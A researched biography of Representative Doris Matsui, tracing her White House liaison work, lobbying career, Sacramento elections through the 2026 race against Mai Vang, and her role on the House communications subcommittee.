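# Doris Matsui: a professional biography, from the Clinton White House to the House Energy and Commerce Committee

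## Education, the Clinton White House and lobbying, 1944 to 2005

Doris Matsui is a Democratic member of the United States House of Representatives from Sacramento, California, and the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that handles telecommunications and much of internet policy. She has held her seat since March 2005, when she won a special election after her husband, Representative Robert (Bob) Matsui, died. On 10 November 2026, the Associated Press declared that Matsui, at age 82, had won another term over a fellow Democrat, Mai Vang (*Democrat Doris Matsui wins reelection to U.S. House*, 2026).

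### How the House works

Congress numbers its two-year terms. The 119th Congress opened in January 2025 and ends in January 2027. Matsui joined the House a few months into the 109th. Voters elect all 435 House members for each Congress. A bill that has not become law by the end of a Congress lapses, and a member who still wants it passed has to reintroduce it in the next one.

The party with more seats in the House, the majority, elects the Speaker, chairs the committees and largely decides which bills the whole House will vote on. The minority party's leader on each committee, called the ranking member, can question witnesses, offer amendments and bargain with the chair but cannot schedule a hearing or a vote.

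Each committee covers a field of law. When a member introduces a bill, the Speaker refers it to the committee that covers its subject, and that committee's chair may send it to a subcommittee, a smaller panel with a narrower subject. The subcommittee can hold hearings, amend the bill in a session called a markup, and send it to the full committee, which can amend it again and report it to the House. The chair can also take no action on a bill, and most bills end this way. A bill that passes the House must also pass the Senate and usually needs the president's signature. A member's influence over a subject therefore depends a good deal on which committee she sits on and whether her party holds the majority.

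### From Poston to Sacramento

Matsui was born on 25 September 1944 at the Poston War Relocation Center in Arizona, one of the camps in which the US government confined Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Her parents and grandparents were among some 120,000 people whom the government forced from their homes, according to Matsui for Congress' campaign biography, *Meet Doris Matsui*. She has no memory of the camp. Her family left when she was three months old, she told Comstock's Magazine for its profile *Doris Matsui Just Won Her 10th Full Term in Congress* (2025). They started again on a small farm in California's Central Valley, and she grew up in the farm town of Dinuba, where she graduated from high school as valedictorian. She earned a psychology degree from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1966 and that year married Bob Matsui, a law student she had met there. They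 settled in Sacramento, his home town.

For the next quarter of a century her public work was unpaid. She belonged to the Junior League of Sacramento, a women's volunteer organisation, and to a group of lawyers' wives. She also became president and board chair of KVIE, the city's public television station, according to *Doris Matsui*, a short biography that House Democrats published around the time she entered Congress. Sandy Smoley, a Republican who once lost a race for Congress to Bob Matsui, told Comstock's Magazine that Doris Matsui learned to lead by volunteering, as did other women of that generation who went on to win office. Volunteering seems to explain how she came to know Sacramento, but it explains less about how she came to know Washington, where the couple moved after Bob entered the House in 1979.

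In September 1987, during the couple's Washington years, the House passed H.R. 442, a bill to apologise formally to the Japanese Americans whom the government had interned and to pay each survivor $20,000. Bob Matsui, who like his wife had been interned as an infant, was among its leading advocates. The bill became the Civil Liberties Act of 1988.

In 2008, Doris Matsui recorded her oral history for the United States Capitol Historical Society as part of a series on six current and former Asian Pacific American members of Congress. In a release from her House office, *Rep. Matsui Recognizes Asian Pacific American Heritage Month* (2008), she said she hoped listeners would see that "the experience of a Japanese American is really the American experience."

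### The Office of Public Liaison

Matsui supported Bill Clinton early in the 1992 presidential campaign and volunteered for him. After he won, she joined the board of his presidential transition team. The board had eight members, according to both the House Democrats' biography of Matsui and Iowa State University's Catt Center, which archives women's political speeches. According to the biography, she helped develop early policy proposals and assemble the cabinet. When the new administration began in January 1993, she was among its first White House appointees, as deputy director of the Office of Public Liaison.

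Gerald Ford set up the Office of Public Liaison in the 1970s, and later presidents have kept it under one name or another. It builds support for the president among organised groups outside government, such as business associations, unions, churches, civil rights organisations and ethnic communities, and reports their views to the White House. Other White House staff decide what the president will propose, or negotiate with members of Congress over the text and count votes. When the president sends Congress a budget, for example, the liaison office finds company heads and association presidents who will endorse it, briefs them, brings them to the White House and encourages them to speak up. It then warns the policy staff which provisions those allies cannot accept. The office cannot issue rules or spend money on programmes, and its influence comes from controlling who gets a briefing, a telephone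 call or an invitation.

Alexis Herman, a former chief of staff of the Democratic National Committee, directed the office from 1993 until 1997, when Clinton nominated her as secretary of labor. The part of her papers that the Clinton Library catalogued as *(2012-0741-F Segment 1) Alexis Herman* gives a fair idea of the office's daily work. Its 983 folders cover subjects including health care reform, the North American Free Trade Agreement and the 1993 budget. One holds an "Economic Package Outreach Strategy" from February 1993, a month into the administration. Others hold memorandums on "CEO validators" (chief executives whose endorsement would make the budget more credible), a draft letter to the heads of the thousand largest companies, and a monthly "Constituency Outreach Matrix". The telecommunications material includes a folder on the "information superhighway" and a report on lifting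 the restrictions that kept the regional Bell telephone companies out of other lines of business. The folder list does not connect Matsui with this material, so it is not good grounds for dating her expertise in telecommunications to these years.

Her own share is harder to isolate. She coordinated relations with private and public bodies in support of Clinton's economic and budget priorities, according to the House Democrats' biography, and she spoke up inside the White House for California and for children, older people and minorities. She also chaired the Nonprofit Liaison Group, which the president appointed to improve relations between the federal government and charities and other nonprofit organisations. The biography credits her with work on several bills:

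- measures to extend health insurance to more children;
- legislation to hire more public school teachers and make college cheaper for working families;
- the anti-crime law that paid for 100,000 more police officers and tightened gun controls.

It adds that she was a leader in the administration's defence of abortion rights. This is her own party's account of a new colleague, and "worked on" is vague. Herman's files contain folders on a 1993 crime bill and on an abortion bill, H.R. 1833, which supports the claim that the office dealt with both subjects. For Matsui herself, the evidence supports only that she lined up outside groups behind bills that other people wrote. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1997 that she also helped to formulate domestic policy, which is plausible at her rank, but the paper gave no example.

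Outreach to Asian Americans is the best documented part of Matsui's White House job, partly because it later drew scrutiny. She was the highest-ranking Asian American there and led an Asian Pacific American Working Group that brought together federal officials and Democratic Party aides. She said its purpose was to make sure people understood the president's accomplishments.

Biographies differ on her title and her dates. Some call her a "deputy special assistant" to the president, including one in SNAC's *Matsui, Doris, 1944-*, an entry in an online index of archives. Better evidence supports "deputy assistant". The Los Angeles Times used that title while she held the post, and it appears in the House Democrats' biography and a congressional biography that SNAC reproduces. It also fits the White House ranks, which run from assistant to the president down to deputy assistant and then special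 assistant. "Deputy special assistant" looks like a blend of the lower two.

The same congressional biography dates her service from 1993 to 1998. SNAC's listing *Records of the Office of the Public Liaison (Clinton Administration)* gives those years as the approximate dates of her office files, which fill 59 linear feet. Giving the dates avoids having to choose between five years and six, which depends on the month she left and on rounding.

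Matsui is also said to have worked with Clinton to create the first White House Initiative on Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, a programme to widen those communities' access to federal services. But Clinton signed the order establishing it in June 1999, after she had left the White House. She could have done groundwork before 1998, for which her working group would have been a natural place, or advised from outside afterwards. The House Democrats' biography, which readily promotes her achievements, does not mention the initiative. The safest conclusion is that she may have helped to prepare it.

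### Outreach and the 1996 campaign

Clinton's re-election campaign drew scrutiny to the office's access. In 1996 the DNC set out to raise large sums from Asian American donors, and it later returned more than $1 million in illegal or improper contributions. Congress and several federal agencies investigated. Matsui's name came up because the party was asking for money from some of the same people she dealt with as a White House official.

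The central document was a 32-page DNC plan from April 1996. William Kaneko, who ran the party's outreach to Asian Americans, wrote that Matsui's working group had met that January and February to draft a strategy for coordinating White House, party and campaign activity in the community. The plan set a $7 million goal and proposed rewarding big donors with invitations to White House events. It also noted that the law might keep government officials out of the fundraising. When the party released the document, Matsui told the Los Angeles Times (*Democratic Aide's Role in Campaign Told*, 1996) that nobody had consulted her in drafting or approving it and that it overstated her role. She described her group's own plan as "very generic" and said, "I've never been involved in fund-raising." She acknowledged helping to promote the president's candidacy among Asian Americans. An administration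 lawyer said White House employees could do political work if they used no government resources for it or arranged repayment.

By May 1997 Justice Department investigators were looking into whether Matsui had coordinated any fundraising from the White House, according to sources quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Fund-Raising Scandal Hits Matsuis on 2 Sides* (1997). The same sources said she was not a target. The newspaper also found that she had requested White House entry clearance at least 24 times in three years for John Huang, a DNC fundraiser at the centre of the inquiries. It reported that she had given Huang and party strategists an official list of several hundred Asian American leaders. Lanny Davis, speaking for the White House, said that "strictly speaking, she probably shouldn't have" made the list available to members of the working group. He added that she recognised the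 error and that, as far as she knew, nobody had used the list to raise money.

The congressional record adds little. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' final report includes a chapter, *Johnny Chung and the White House "Subway"* (1998), on a California businessman who gave heavily to the party and often visited the White House. In January 1995 Chung wrote to Matsui that he would be arranging many visits by Asian business leaders in support of the DNC. The letter is evidence of what Chung was offering, but not of how she responded. Together, the material supports the narrow criticism that Matsui, as a liaison official, allowed a government list to reach party fundraisers in an election year when the White House closely linked outreach and campaigning. It does not show that she solicited money.

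Some Asian American leaders complained instead that Matsui and her husband had not defended the community firmly enough against the suspicion the scandal cast on donors with Asian names. Mike McCurry, the White House press secretary, answered that she had worked hard to involve Asian Americans fully in the administration's work.

### Collier Shannon Scott

Matsui left the White House in 1998 for Collier Shannon Scott, a Washington law firm with a lobbying practice, where she was a senior adviser and director of government relations and public policy. She argued outside groups' case to the government, after asking such groups to support the government's plans while at the White House. She also held unpaid public roles, including a seat on the board of the Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institution, to which Clinton appointed her in 2000.

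Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, reported in *Matsui Poised to Win* (2005) that her clients included technology manufacturers and telecommunications companies. The House subcommittee on which she is now the senior Democrat helps regulate these industries, so it would be useful to know which companies they were and which bills they cared about. Since 1995, federal law has required lobbyists to register their clients and report the issues they work on.

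The only client that anyone has tied to Matsui by name is the Tobacco Products Manufacturers Coalition. *Doris Matsui Research* (2026), the Working Families Party's opposition-research file from her latest campaign, cites federal filings from 2005 that list her as a lobbyist for the coalition. The client's name alone does not show what she did for it or for how long. The fildate also does not establish that she lobbied while running for Congress, because lobbyists then reported every six months, and a report filed early in 2005 would normally have covered the second half of 2004. The entry *Scott Sinder* in LittleSis, a database of ties between influential people, lists clients associated with her former colleagues at the firm, including the chipmaker Intel, the mortgage company Fannie Mae and a medical technology association, but does not link any of these three to Matsui personally.

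She was still director of government relations in January 2005, when Roll Call's *All Eyes Focused on Matsui Widow* (2005) assessed her chances of succeeding her husband. How to describe that job became a minor political issue. Roll Call called her a lobbyist in *Foes Gang Up on Matsui* (2005), which also quoted her first television advertisement: "I've been a public advocate all my life." The congressional biography uses the term "professional advocate". The California Secretary of State's official list, *Candidates for March 08, 2005 Special Primary Election* (2005), gives her occupation as "Policy Advisor".

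## Winning and keeping the Sacramento seat, 2005 to 2026

Bob Matsui died on 1 January 2005, two months after Sacramento had elected him to a 14th term. Under the Constitution, only an election called by the state's governor can fill a vacant House seat, whereas many states let their governors appoint temporary senators.

In 2005, California put every candidate in a special election on one ballot, whatever their party. A candidate who won more than half the votes took the seat outright. If nobody did, the leading candidate from each party advanced to a runoff some weeks later. Because there was so little time to campaign, the rule favoured candidates voters already knew.

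### The 2005 special election

Doris Matsui told supporters on 9 January, the day after her husband's funeral, that she would run. Democratic Party officials soon backed her. On 8 March she easily beat the eleven other candidates on the ballot, winning 56,175 votes, or 67.65% of all ballots cast (just over 68% excluding blank and invalid ones). Julie Padilla, also a Democrat, came second with 7,158 votes (8.62%), and John Flynn, a Republican, came third with 6,559 (7.90%). Since Matsui had a majority, there was no runoff. Turnout was under 28%. She took the oath of office on 10 March, although her official service dates from election day.

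Political writers call this route into Congress widow's succession, in which a woman wins the seat her husband held when he died. Mae Nolan of San Francisco was the first to do it, in 1923, and she left Congress two years later. A widow gave party leaders a familiar surname and a way to delay a fight over who should hold the seat long term. The next widow after Matsui to win her husband's seat was Julia Letlow of Louisiana, in 2021.

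The label fits Matsui by that definition, but less well if it implies that she was a stand-in with no political experience of her own. After working in the Clinton White House and at the lobbying firm, she knew Washington better than most new members do. She has also held the seat for 21 years, not far short of her husband's 26.

Matsui's marriage probably gave her the opening and a good part of the vote, and her career gave party officials a reason to think she could do the job. Her career does not explain the size or speed of her victory, because she had never run for office and most of her paid work had been in Washington. A former White House aide with another surname might have won the seat, but probably would not have united the party so quickly or held the nearest rival below 9%.

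### One seat, three numbers

Matsui has represented Sacramento-based districts under three different numbers because California redraws its congressional districts after each census and often renumbers them. *Doris Matsui*, an entry on the election-history site JoinCalifornia, lists her victories in the 5th district from 2005 to 2010, the 6th from 2012 to 2020 and the 7th from 2022.

She won at least two-thirds of the vote in all ten general elections from 2006 to 2024. Her results since 2018 look like a steady decline:

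| Year | District | Primary share | November share | November opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6th | 87.85% | 80.43% | Democrat |
| 2020 | 6th | 70.19% | 73.34% | Republican |
| 2022 | 7th | 63.19% | 68.26% | Republican |
| 2024 | 7th | 56.46% | 66.75% | Republican |
| 2026 | 7th, redrawn | 29.09% | 53.3% (incomplete count) | Democrat |

The 2018 figure makes the fall look larger than it was. Matsui's opponent that November was Jrmar Jefferson, a fellow Democrat, according to The Elections Geek, a small site that compiles results, so Republicans had no candidate of their own. In 2016, against a Republican, she had taken 75.43%. The drop between 2020 and 2022 coincided with new district boundaries, so it is hard to separate a change in her popularity from a change in the electorate. In 2024 she beat the Republican Tom Silva by 197,429 votes to 98,341, according to the California Secretary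 of State, and 93% of her votes came from Sacramento County.

In hindsight, the shares in the primary column were the better warning, but they are still weak evidence because a candidate's primary share depends heavily on how many others run.

### The 2026 primary

Since 2012, California has used a top-two primary for its regular congressional elections. All candidates run on one ballot, and the two with the most votes advance to the November election regardless of party (Associated Press, via AccessNorthGa, 2026). Even a candidate who wins a majority in the primary must run again in November, whereas a majority in the 2005 special primary was enough to win the seat.

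The system matters most in one-sided districts. In September 2025, Democrats made up 49% of registered voters in Matsui's district and Republicans 21%. A Republican had little chance of beating her in November, so she had more reason to fear another Democrat.

Her district's boundaries also changed before the 2026 election. In November 2025, California voters approved Proposition 50, which replaced the state's congressional map with one designed to win Democrats five more seats. Matsui's district lost its part of Yolo County, west of Sacramento, and gained parts of El Dorado County, in the foothills to the east, and San Joaquin County, to the south. The changes made the district slightly less Democratic, according to Abridged's *Matsui clinches runoff spot, Vang rises in race to represent Sacramento* (2026). Abridged is the news site of KVIE, the public television station whose board Matsui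 once chaired.

Mai Vang, a teacher and Sacramento city councilmember, entered the race in 2025. In an early test in January 2026, Matsui beat her nearest opponent by 57% to 34% in a vote of state party delegates. Elk Grove Citizen's *Matsui Wins Majority of Democratic Party Delegate Vote* (2026), a news release from Matsui's office, presented this as a commanding majority. Still, a third of the delegates who voted preferred a single challenger to a member with two decades in office.

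Matsui led Vang by about six points on the night of the 2 June primary. Ballots from El Dorado County then briefly put Zachariah Wooden, a 25-year-old Republican student, ahead of Vang, who fell to third place. Later counts favoured Vang, and by 9 June she had passed both Wooden and Matsui (Rodriguez, 2026, *Vang pulls ahead of incumbent Matsui in Congressional District 7 primary race*). She finished with 30.8%, and Matsui came second with 61,114 votes, or 29.09%.

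California's top-two primary system probably helped Matsui. She finished behind another Democrat, and in a state where each party holds its own primary she would have lost the nomination. Under California's rules she had another five months to campaign before the general election, where Republicans and independents had to choose between two Democrats or leave the contest blank. The comparison is rough, since the candidates would have campaigned differently under other rules.

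### Vang's case and Matsui's answer

Vang, at 41, was half Matsui's age. A press release, Mai Vang's campaign's *Councilmember Mai Vang Overtakes Doris Matsui in CA-07* (2026), described the election as a choice between a new generation of leadership and years of insider politics. Vang, the daughter of Hmong refugees, also campaigned for:

- Medicare for All, a single public health insurance programme;
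- help with the cost of living for working families;
- tighter control of AI companies and data centres;
- the abolition of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency.

Vang was more critical than Matsui of US support for Israel, and she argued that a representative should not depend on big donors. She said her candidacy gave voters "another choice on the ballot for the first time in 21 years" (Leathley, 2026, *Matsui defeats Vang to hold Sacramento-area seat in Congress*). This was not literally true, as Matsui had faced an opponent every time, including a Democrat in 2018, but Vang was the first with a realistic chance of winning.

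Matsui answered that "what we really need now is experienced leadership." Her campaign pointed to federal money for flood protection, health care projects and clean energy in the district. Flood protection is an effective local argument because Sacramento lies where two large rivers meet and depends on levees. Her share of the credit for the money is hard to judge, because Congress as a whole approves spending, federal agencies distribute much of it, and California's senators and neighbouring House members often press for the same projects.

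She also presented herself as an opponent of President Trump, whom she had twice voted to impeach. On election night in June, she said she had fought against ICE and that the country needed universal health care. On those two subjects, the candidates disagreed more about how far to go than about the direction, which may be why so much of the argument was about age, experience and money.

Matsui had the backing of Governor Gavin Newsom and Sacramento's mayor, Kevin McCarty. Even so, Nathan Gonzales, who edits the election newsletter Inside Elections, judged in July that she was "at significant risk of losing re-election". Younger progressives had just beaten long-serving Democrats in New York and Colorado, and Gonzales thought her long experience could count against her with voters who wanted a more combative party, according to Rodriguez (2026), in *Where does the party go next?*

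The autumn campaign was harsh. At an August debate, Vang pressed Matsui about her campaign donations and investments. Advertisements supporting Matsui accused Vang of frequent absences from her local government posts, and Matsui's campaign attacked her for appearing on a livestream with Hasan Piker, a left-wing commentator.

### Campaign money

Matsui raised $7.8 million and spent about $6.1 million, while Vang raised about $1.8 million and spent about $1.4 million. These totals come from OpenSecrets, a research group that compiles federal campaign filings, as cited by Leathley (2026) in *Vang to hold Matsui 'accountable' and keep 'options open'*. By these totals, Matsui spent a little over four times as much as Vang. Vang's campaign said she was outspent eight to one, which could be right only if it counted outside groups or spending that these totals leave out.

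Vang mainly criticized the sources of Matsui's campaign money, particularly corporate political action committees (PACs). Federal law bars companies from giving their own funds to candidates for Congress, but a company can run a PAC that collects voluntary donations, mainly from its managers and shareholders. The PAC can usually give a candidate up to $5,000 for the primary and another $5,000 for the general election. Leathley reported, again citing OpenSecrets, that Vang took no money from business PACs.

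The complaint has some merit because Matsui's subcommittee post gives telephone, cable and technology companies an obvious reason to want her goodwill. Candidates must report every PAC contribution to the Federal Election Commission, and those reports can show which companies supported her and whether they gave more as she rose in rank.

PAC receipts cannot show that a donation changed Matsui's vote. Companies tend to give to members who already agree with them and to whoever holds the relevant committee post. Stronger evidence would be a change in her position soon after a donation, or her support for a provision she had opposed until a donor asked for it. PAC receipts also leave out some of an industry's money, since executives can donate as individuals and outside groups can spend without limit if they do not coordinate with the candidate. A candidate who refuses corporate PAC money may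 therefore still have industry support.

In 2026, Matsui's own money may have mattered more than any industry's. She put nearly $7 million into the race, according to *Vang releases statement on AP projection of Matsui Victory* (Gougherty, 2026), an article on a local news site. That would leave only about $1 million of the $7.8 million total from everyone else, although the two figures may not cover the same dates. If they are roughly right, corporate PACs paid for a small part of this campaign, and a better criticism is that Matsui could afford to outspend a challenger who relied on donors. PAC money could have mattered more in earlier years, when she faced weaker opponents and had less need to spend her own.

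### The November result

Matsui led in every count after election day, 3 November, but her lead shrank. When the Associated Press called the race on 10 November, her share had fallen from 55.8% earlier that day to 53.3%, against Vang's 46.7%. She was about 15,000 votes ahead, with about 88% of the vote counted. Paul Mitchell, a political data expert, said Vang had no viable way to catch up. Vang's campaign acknowledged the call but declined to concede until officials had counted every vote, and it expected the gap to narrow in Sacramento County.

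Vang won the Sacramento County part of the district. Sacramento County Elections' *Election Results* (2026), a nearly complete count dated 20 November, lists 94,127 votes (51.61%) for Vang and 88,264 (48.39%) for Matsui. Matsui therefore won the seat through the parts of El Dorado and San Joaquin counties that Proposition 50 had added, where she needed a combined lead of more than 5,800 votes.

Republicans and independents probably supplied much of that lead. El Dorado is more conservative than Sacramento. In 2024, voters in the part of the county then in the 5th district chose the Republican candidate by 46,898 to 28,862, according to the California Secretary of State. With two Democrats on the ballot, such voters may have preferred the more moderate one. Others seem to have skipped the race. In Sacramento County, 11% of those who voted in the district left it blank, compared with 3% in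 the neighbouring 3rd district, where a Democrat faced a Republican.

Matsui called the result a mandate for steady leadership, Gougherty reported. That description is generous, because her win depended on areas new to her, and a majority of voters in the county she had represented since 2005 chose someone else. Some of her colleagues did worse. In Los Angeles, Representative Jimmy Gomez lost his seat to Angela Gonzalez-Torres, a democratic socialist.

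The final margin may differ from the one on 10 November. Counties had until 3 December to certify their results (Peterson, 2026, *Almost 70% of El Dorado County registered voters cast ballots*), with certified statewide totals due to be posted by 11 December (California Secretary of State, 2026, *Election Results*). Matsui's plans for 2028 are unclear, and Vang's spokesman did not rule out another run for office.

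## Posts on the Energy and Commerce Committee

Matsui has been the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Communications and Technology since January 2023. The post is prominent, but Republicans have controlled the House since then, so she has had little control over what the subcommittee does. Her win in November 2026 kept her in line to chair it, which would be her first time chairing a House subcommittee.

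### What the committee covers

The House Energy and Commerce Committee dates from 1795 and has the broadest jurisdiction of any authorizing committee in Congress, according to its website. Authorizing committees write the laws that create federal programmes and set their terms, while the Appropriations Committee decides each year how much money most of those programmes receive. The *Rules of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2025) list energy, public health, biomedical research, consumer protection and communications among the committee's subjects.

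Matsui had lobbied on telecommunications, financial services and medical technology, according to *Current Asian and Pacific Islander American Members* (2018), part of an official House history. The committee's subjects include telecommunications and medical technology.

The Communications and Technology Subcommittee deals with telephone, broadband, broadcasting and emergency communications, along with cybersecurity and privacy. The Benton Institute's *Broadband Priorities of New House Communications Subcommittee Democrats* (2025) notes that it also oversees two agencies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates communications companies. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, manages the government's own spectrum and awards broadband grants. Members can call officials to testify, ask for documents and, if they dislike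 the answers, draft a bill to change what the agency may do, but the subcommittee cannot overrule an agency decision by itself.

### Chair, vice chair and ranking member

A subcommittee chair decides which subjects get a hearing and which bills get a markup, and chooses most of the witnesses, but the full committee chair must approve the dates. The subcommittee chair also frames the argument, as when the Republican majority titled a March 2025 broadband hearing "Fixing Biden's Broadband Blunder".

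Control of the agenda can matter more than the number of members who support a bill. In 2024, the Affordable Connectivity Program, which helped low-income households pay for internet service, was running out of money. A bill to extend it had 232 cosponsors, more than half the House, including every Democrat who sat on the subcommittee the following year. Republican leaders never called a vote, and the program ended that June.

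The chair of the full committee names a majority member of each subcommittee as its vice chair. Under the committee's rules, the vice chair's only duty is to preside when the subcommittee chair is temporarily absent. The post can be a sign that a member is important to the party, but it gives that member no right to become chair.

At a subcommittee hearing, the ranking member gets five minutes for an opening statement, the same as the chair, and usually chooses the minority's witnesses, but she cannot set the agenda.

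Hudiburg (2025) explains in *House Rule XI and Committee Rules that Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* that some committee rules require the chair to consult the ranking member, while others require her agreement. A chair who only has to consult her can still go ahead over her objection. Even where Energy and Commerce requires agreement, the majority can often act without it. For example, the chair can shorten the notice for a markup if the ranking member agrees, but a simple majority vote can also shorten it.

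### From the Rules Committee to ranking member

Matsui's first assignment in 2005 was to the Rules Committee, which decides how long the House will debate a bill and which amendments members may offer. Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic leader, nominated the party's members of that committee, so the choice suggests that she trusted Matsui from the start. Matsui also sat on the Science Committee in the 109th Congress and on Transportation and Infrastructure in the 110th.

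Matsui joined the Energy and Commerce Committee in June 2008. She also stayed on the Rules Committee until the 111th Congress ended in January 2011, and was vice chair of one of the Rules Committee's subcommittees for her last four years there. Democrats class both committees as exclusive, so a member of one normally sits on few or no others. Under the party's current rules, a member would need a waiver to sit on both.

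Accounts of this period differ on her part in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. *Biography*, a page from her office, says she "helped author" it. The official House history credits her with helping Pelosi move the bill through the Rules Committee, a narrower claim that is easier to believe. Even that history is not fully independent, because the House let sitting members review their profiles before publication.

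In 2017 Matsui sat on four Energy and Commerce subcommittees, the usual limit: Health, Communications and Technology, Environment, and Digital Commerce and Consumer Protection. Democrats renamed the environment panel Environment and Climate Change in 2019, and she has since served on the Energy subcommittee too. Her clearest result in health was the Excellence in Mental Health Act, which Congress enacted in 2014 and which set up community behavioural health clinics.

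Matsui's early successes on broadband came through the FCC, during years when Democrats were in the minority and her bills had little chance of passing. She had proposed extending Lifeline, a federal discount on telephone service for poor households, to cover internet access, and the FCC did so in 2016. *Technology*, a page from her office, reports this change and says the agency also built her bill against paid "fast lanes" into its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from favouring some online traffic over other traffic. Many others urged the FCC to make these changes, so it is difficult to say how much difference she made. Agency rules are also easier to undo than laws. The FCC repealed the net neutrality rules in 2017, and a federal appeals court struck down a revived version in January 2025.

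Democrats regained the House in 2019, and Matsui became vice chair of the subcommittee under Mike Doyle of Pennsylvania. Eggerton's *Rep. Matsui Named Vice Chair of Communications Subcommittee* reports that she said she would use the post to promote 5G mobile networks and innovation. Doyle retired when the 117th Congress ended, just as Democrats lost their majority. Matsui's colleagues elected her ranking member on 27 January 2023, according to her office's *Matsui Voted Ranking Member of House Energy and Commerce Subcommittee* (2023), and re-elected her in January 2025.

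| Congress | House majority | Subcommittee chair | Matsui's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116th (2019–2021) | Democratic | Mike Doyle | Vice chair |
| 117th (2021–2023) | Democratic | Mike Doyle | Vice chair |
| 118th (2023–2025) | Republican | Bob Latta | Ranking member |
| 119th (2025–2027) | Republican | Richard Hudson | Ranking member |

### The fight over BEAD

Much of her work as ranking member since 2025 has concerned the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme. Congress created it in 2021 with $42.45 billion to bring high-speed internet to places without it. NTIA divides the money among the states, each state chooses companies to build the networks, and NTIA must approve the state's plan before construction can start.

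In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped BEAD's preference for fibre-optic cable and made states reopen their bidding so that satellite and wireless companies could compete on more equal terms. It also removed requirements meant to keep prices down for customers. The administration argued that these changes would connect people for less money. Republicans also pointed out that BEAD had not connected any homes by the time President Biden left office, more than three years after Congress passed the law.

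Matsui objects that the changes caused more delay and removed protections Congress had intended. She made the case on 18 November 2025, when the subcommittee marked up 28 bills, most of them about permits for building broadband networks. In her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (Matsui, 2025), she accused the administration of "freezing funds, forcing restarts, and stripping affordability protections". She said California still needed BEAD money to reach farming communities in the Sacramento Delta and places without service 20 minutes outside the city.

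Matsui asked the subcommittee to approve the DIGITAL Applications Act, a bill she co-leads that would create a single online portal for permits to build on federal land. She opposed bills that would set deadlines for local governments and automatically approve a project if officials missed them. She argued that towns needed more staff and money to work faster, and that automatic approval would lead to mistakes and shut out residents. The weakness in her position is that more staff would cost money, and a company waiting on a slow permit office would have no remedy in the meantime. Republicans had enough votes to send the deadline bills to the full committee without her support.

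The administration did not give way on BEAD. By the NTIA oversight hearing on 30 June 2026, seven months later, California was still waiting for the agency's final approval. According to Matsui's *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026), NTIA was also holding more than $20 billion that states had not needed for construction, and it had missed its own deadline for telling them whether they could spend it. She wanted states to be allowed to use that money to help people afford and learn to use an internet connection.

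She asked NTIA three main questions: when states would have certainty about their funding, what legal authority the agency had for conditions Congress never enacted, and when states could finish the work. She objected in particular to pressure on states over their own broadband prices, net neutrality rules and AI laws. She also said it was illegal to cancel nearly $3 billion in grants from Digital Equity, a related programme for digital skills and access. The cancelled grants included $70 million for a California project that she said would have helped more than 500,000 households.

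A hearing like this puts an agency's position on the record, and members can follow up with written questions. But the committee's rule on those questions sets no deadline for witnesses to reply, and a ranking member cannot call the agency back for another hearing. In November, Matsui still named the administration's accountability as a priority for the next Congress, so the June hearing evidently had not settled the matter for her.

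### Where she worked with Republicans

There was more agreement at the public-safety markup of 15 January 2026, where the subcommittee took up six bipartisan bills on emergency communications. Matsui had worked on two of them with Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican. She supported advancing the bills and also asked for better reporting of network outages and full funding for Next Generation 9-1-1, which would let emergency call centres receive texts, images and video over internet-based networks. Her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026) for the markup treats that funding as a future commitment that she did not expect the day's bills to provide.

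She and Hudson also lead a working group on the Universal Service Fund with members of the Senate. The fund collects money from telecommunications companies, which usually pass the cost on to customers, and spends it on service for rural areas, schools, libraries, health care providers and low-income households. Matsui's *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026) for a hearing on 22 July says the group aims to preserve and modernise those programmes. She also promoted her Digital Opportunity Foundation Act, which would bring public and private partners together to help people get devices, online skills and an internet connection.

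This cooperation is probably the most useful thing a ranking member can offer her party. When a bill needs Democratic votes in the Senate, the chair has good reason to bargain with Matsui, who can bring him support or withhold it. She had no comparable leverage on BEAD because the administration could act without a new law.

On 16 November 2026, Matsui joined Representatives Jimmy Panetta and Mike Thompson and Senator Adam Schiff in urging the FCC to drop a plan that would clear the way for AT&T to end landline service in California (Office of Doris Matsui, *Matsui and Colleagues Call on FCC to Abandon Agenda*, 2026). The FCC went ahead within days and partly blocked the state's rules on old copper telephone networks. California had already sued the agency in June over its claim that it could block such rules, according to headlines that ran beside Keith (2026), *Energy and Commerce Committee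 Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, on the trade news site Broadband Breakfast.

### Prospects for the 120th Congress

A week after the election, the law firm K&L Gates reported in *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) that Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats in January 2027. With her party in charge of the committees, Matsui plans to focus mainly on broadband affordability and the Trump administration's accountability, with tougher oversight of the FCC, according to *Matsui Puts Broadband Affordability, FCC Accountability at Center of Next Congress* (Keith, 2026).

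As chair, she could call NTIA officials to testify about the unspent BEAD money, and call them back if their answers were poor. She could also reintroduce her bills and give them a hearing and a markup. The full committee chair would still control the calendar and decide whether to issue subpoenas. Reviving the internet discount would be harder than investigating NTIA, because it would need new money, the Senate's agreement and probably President Trump's signature.

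She would also have no vote on FCC commissioners, since only the Senate confirms them. In October, House Democrats wanted the Senate to pair the nomination of Danielle Thumann, a Republican, with the renomination of Anna Gomez, a Democratic commissioner, as Neenan (2026) reported in *House Dems Want Thumann Nomination Paired with Gomez Renomination*. In November, Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, refused to delay the committee's vote on Thumann.

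Matsui needs her party's approval to become a subcommittee chair. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing House Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures* (2025), Democrats on Energy and Commerce bid for subcommittees in order of their seniority on the full committee. A majority of those Democrats must approve each choice, usually by voice vote. Because the committee is exclusive, the choice then goes to the Steering and Policy Committee, a leadership panel that can weigh merit, party loyalty and diversity as well as length of service. The whole Democratic caucus votes only in certain cases, such as when 50 members request it.

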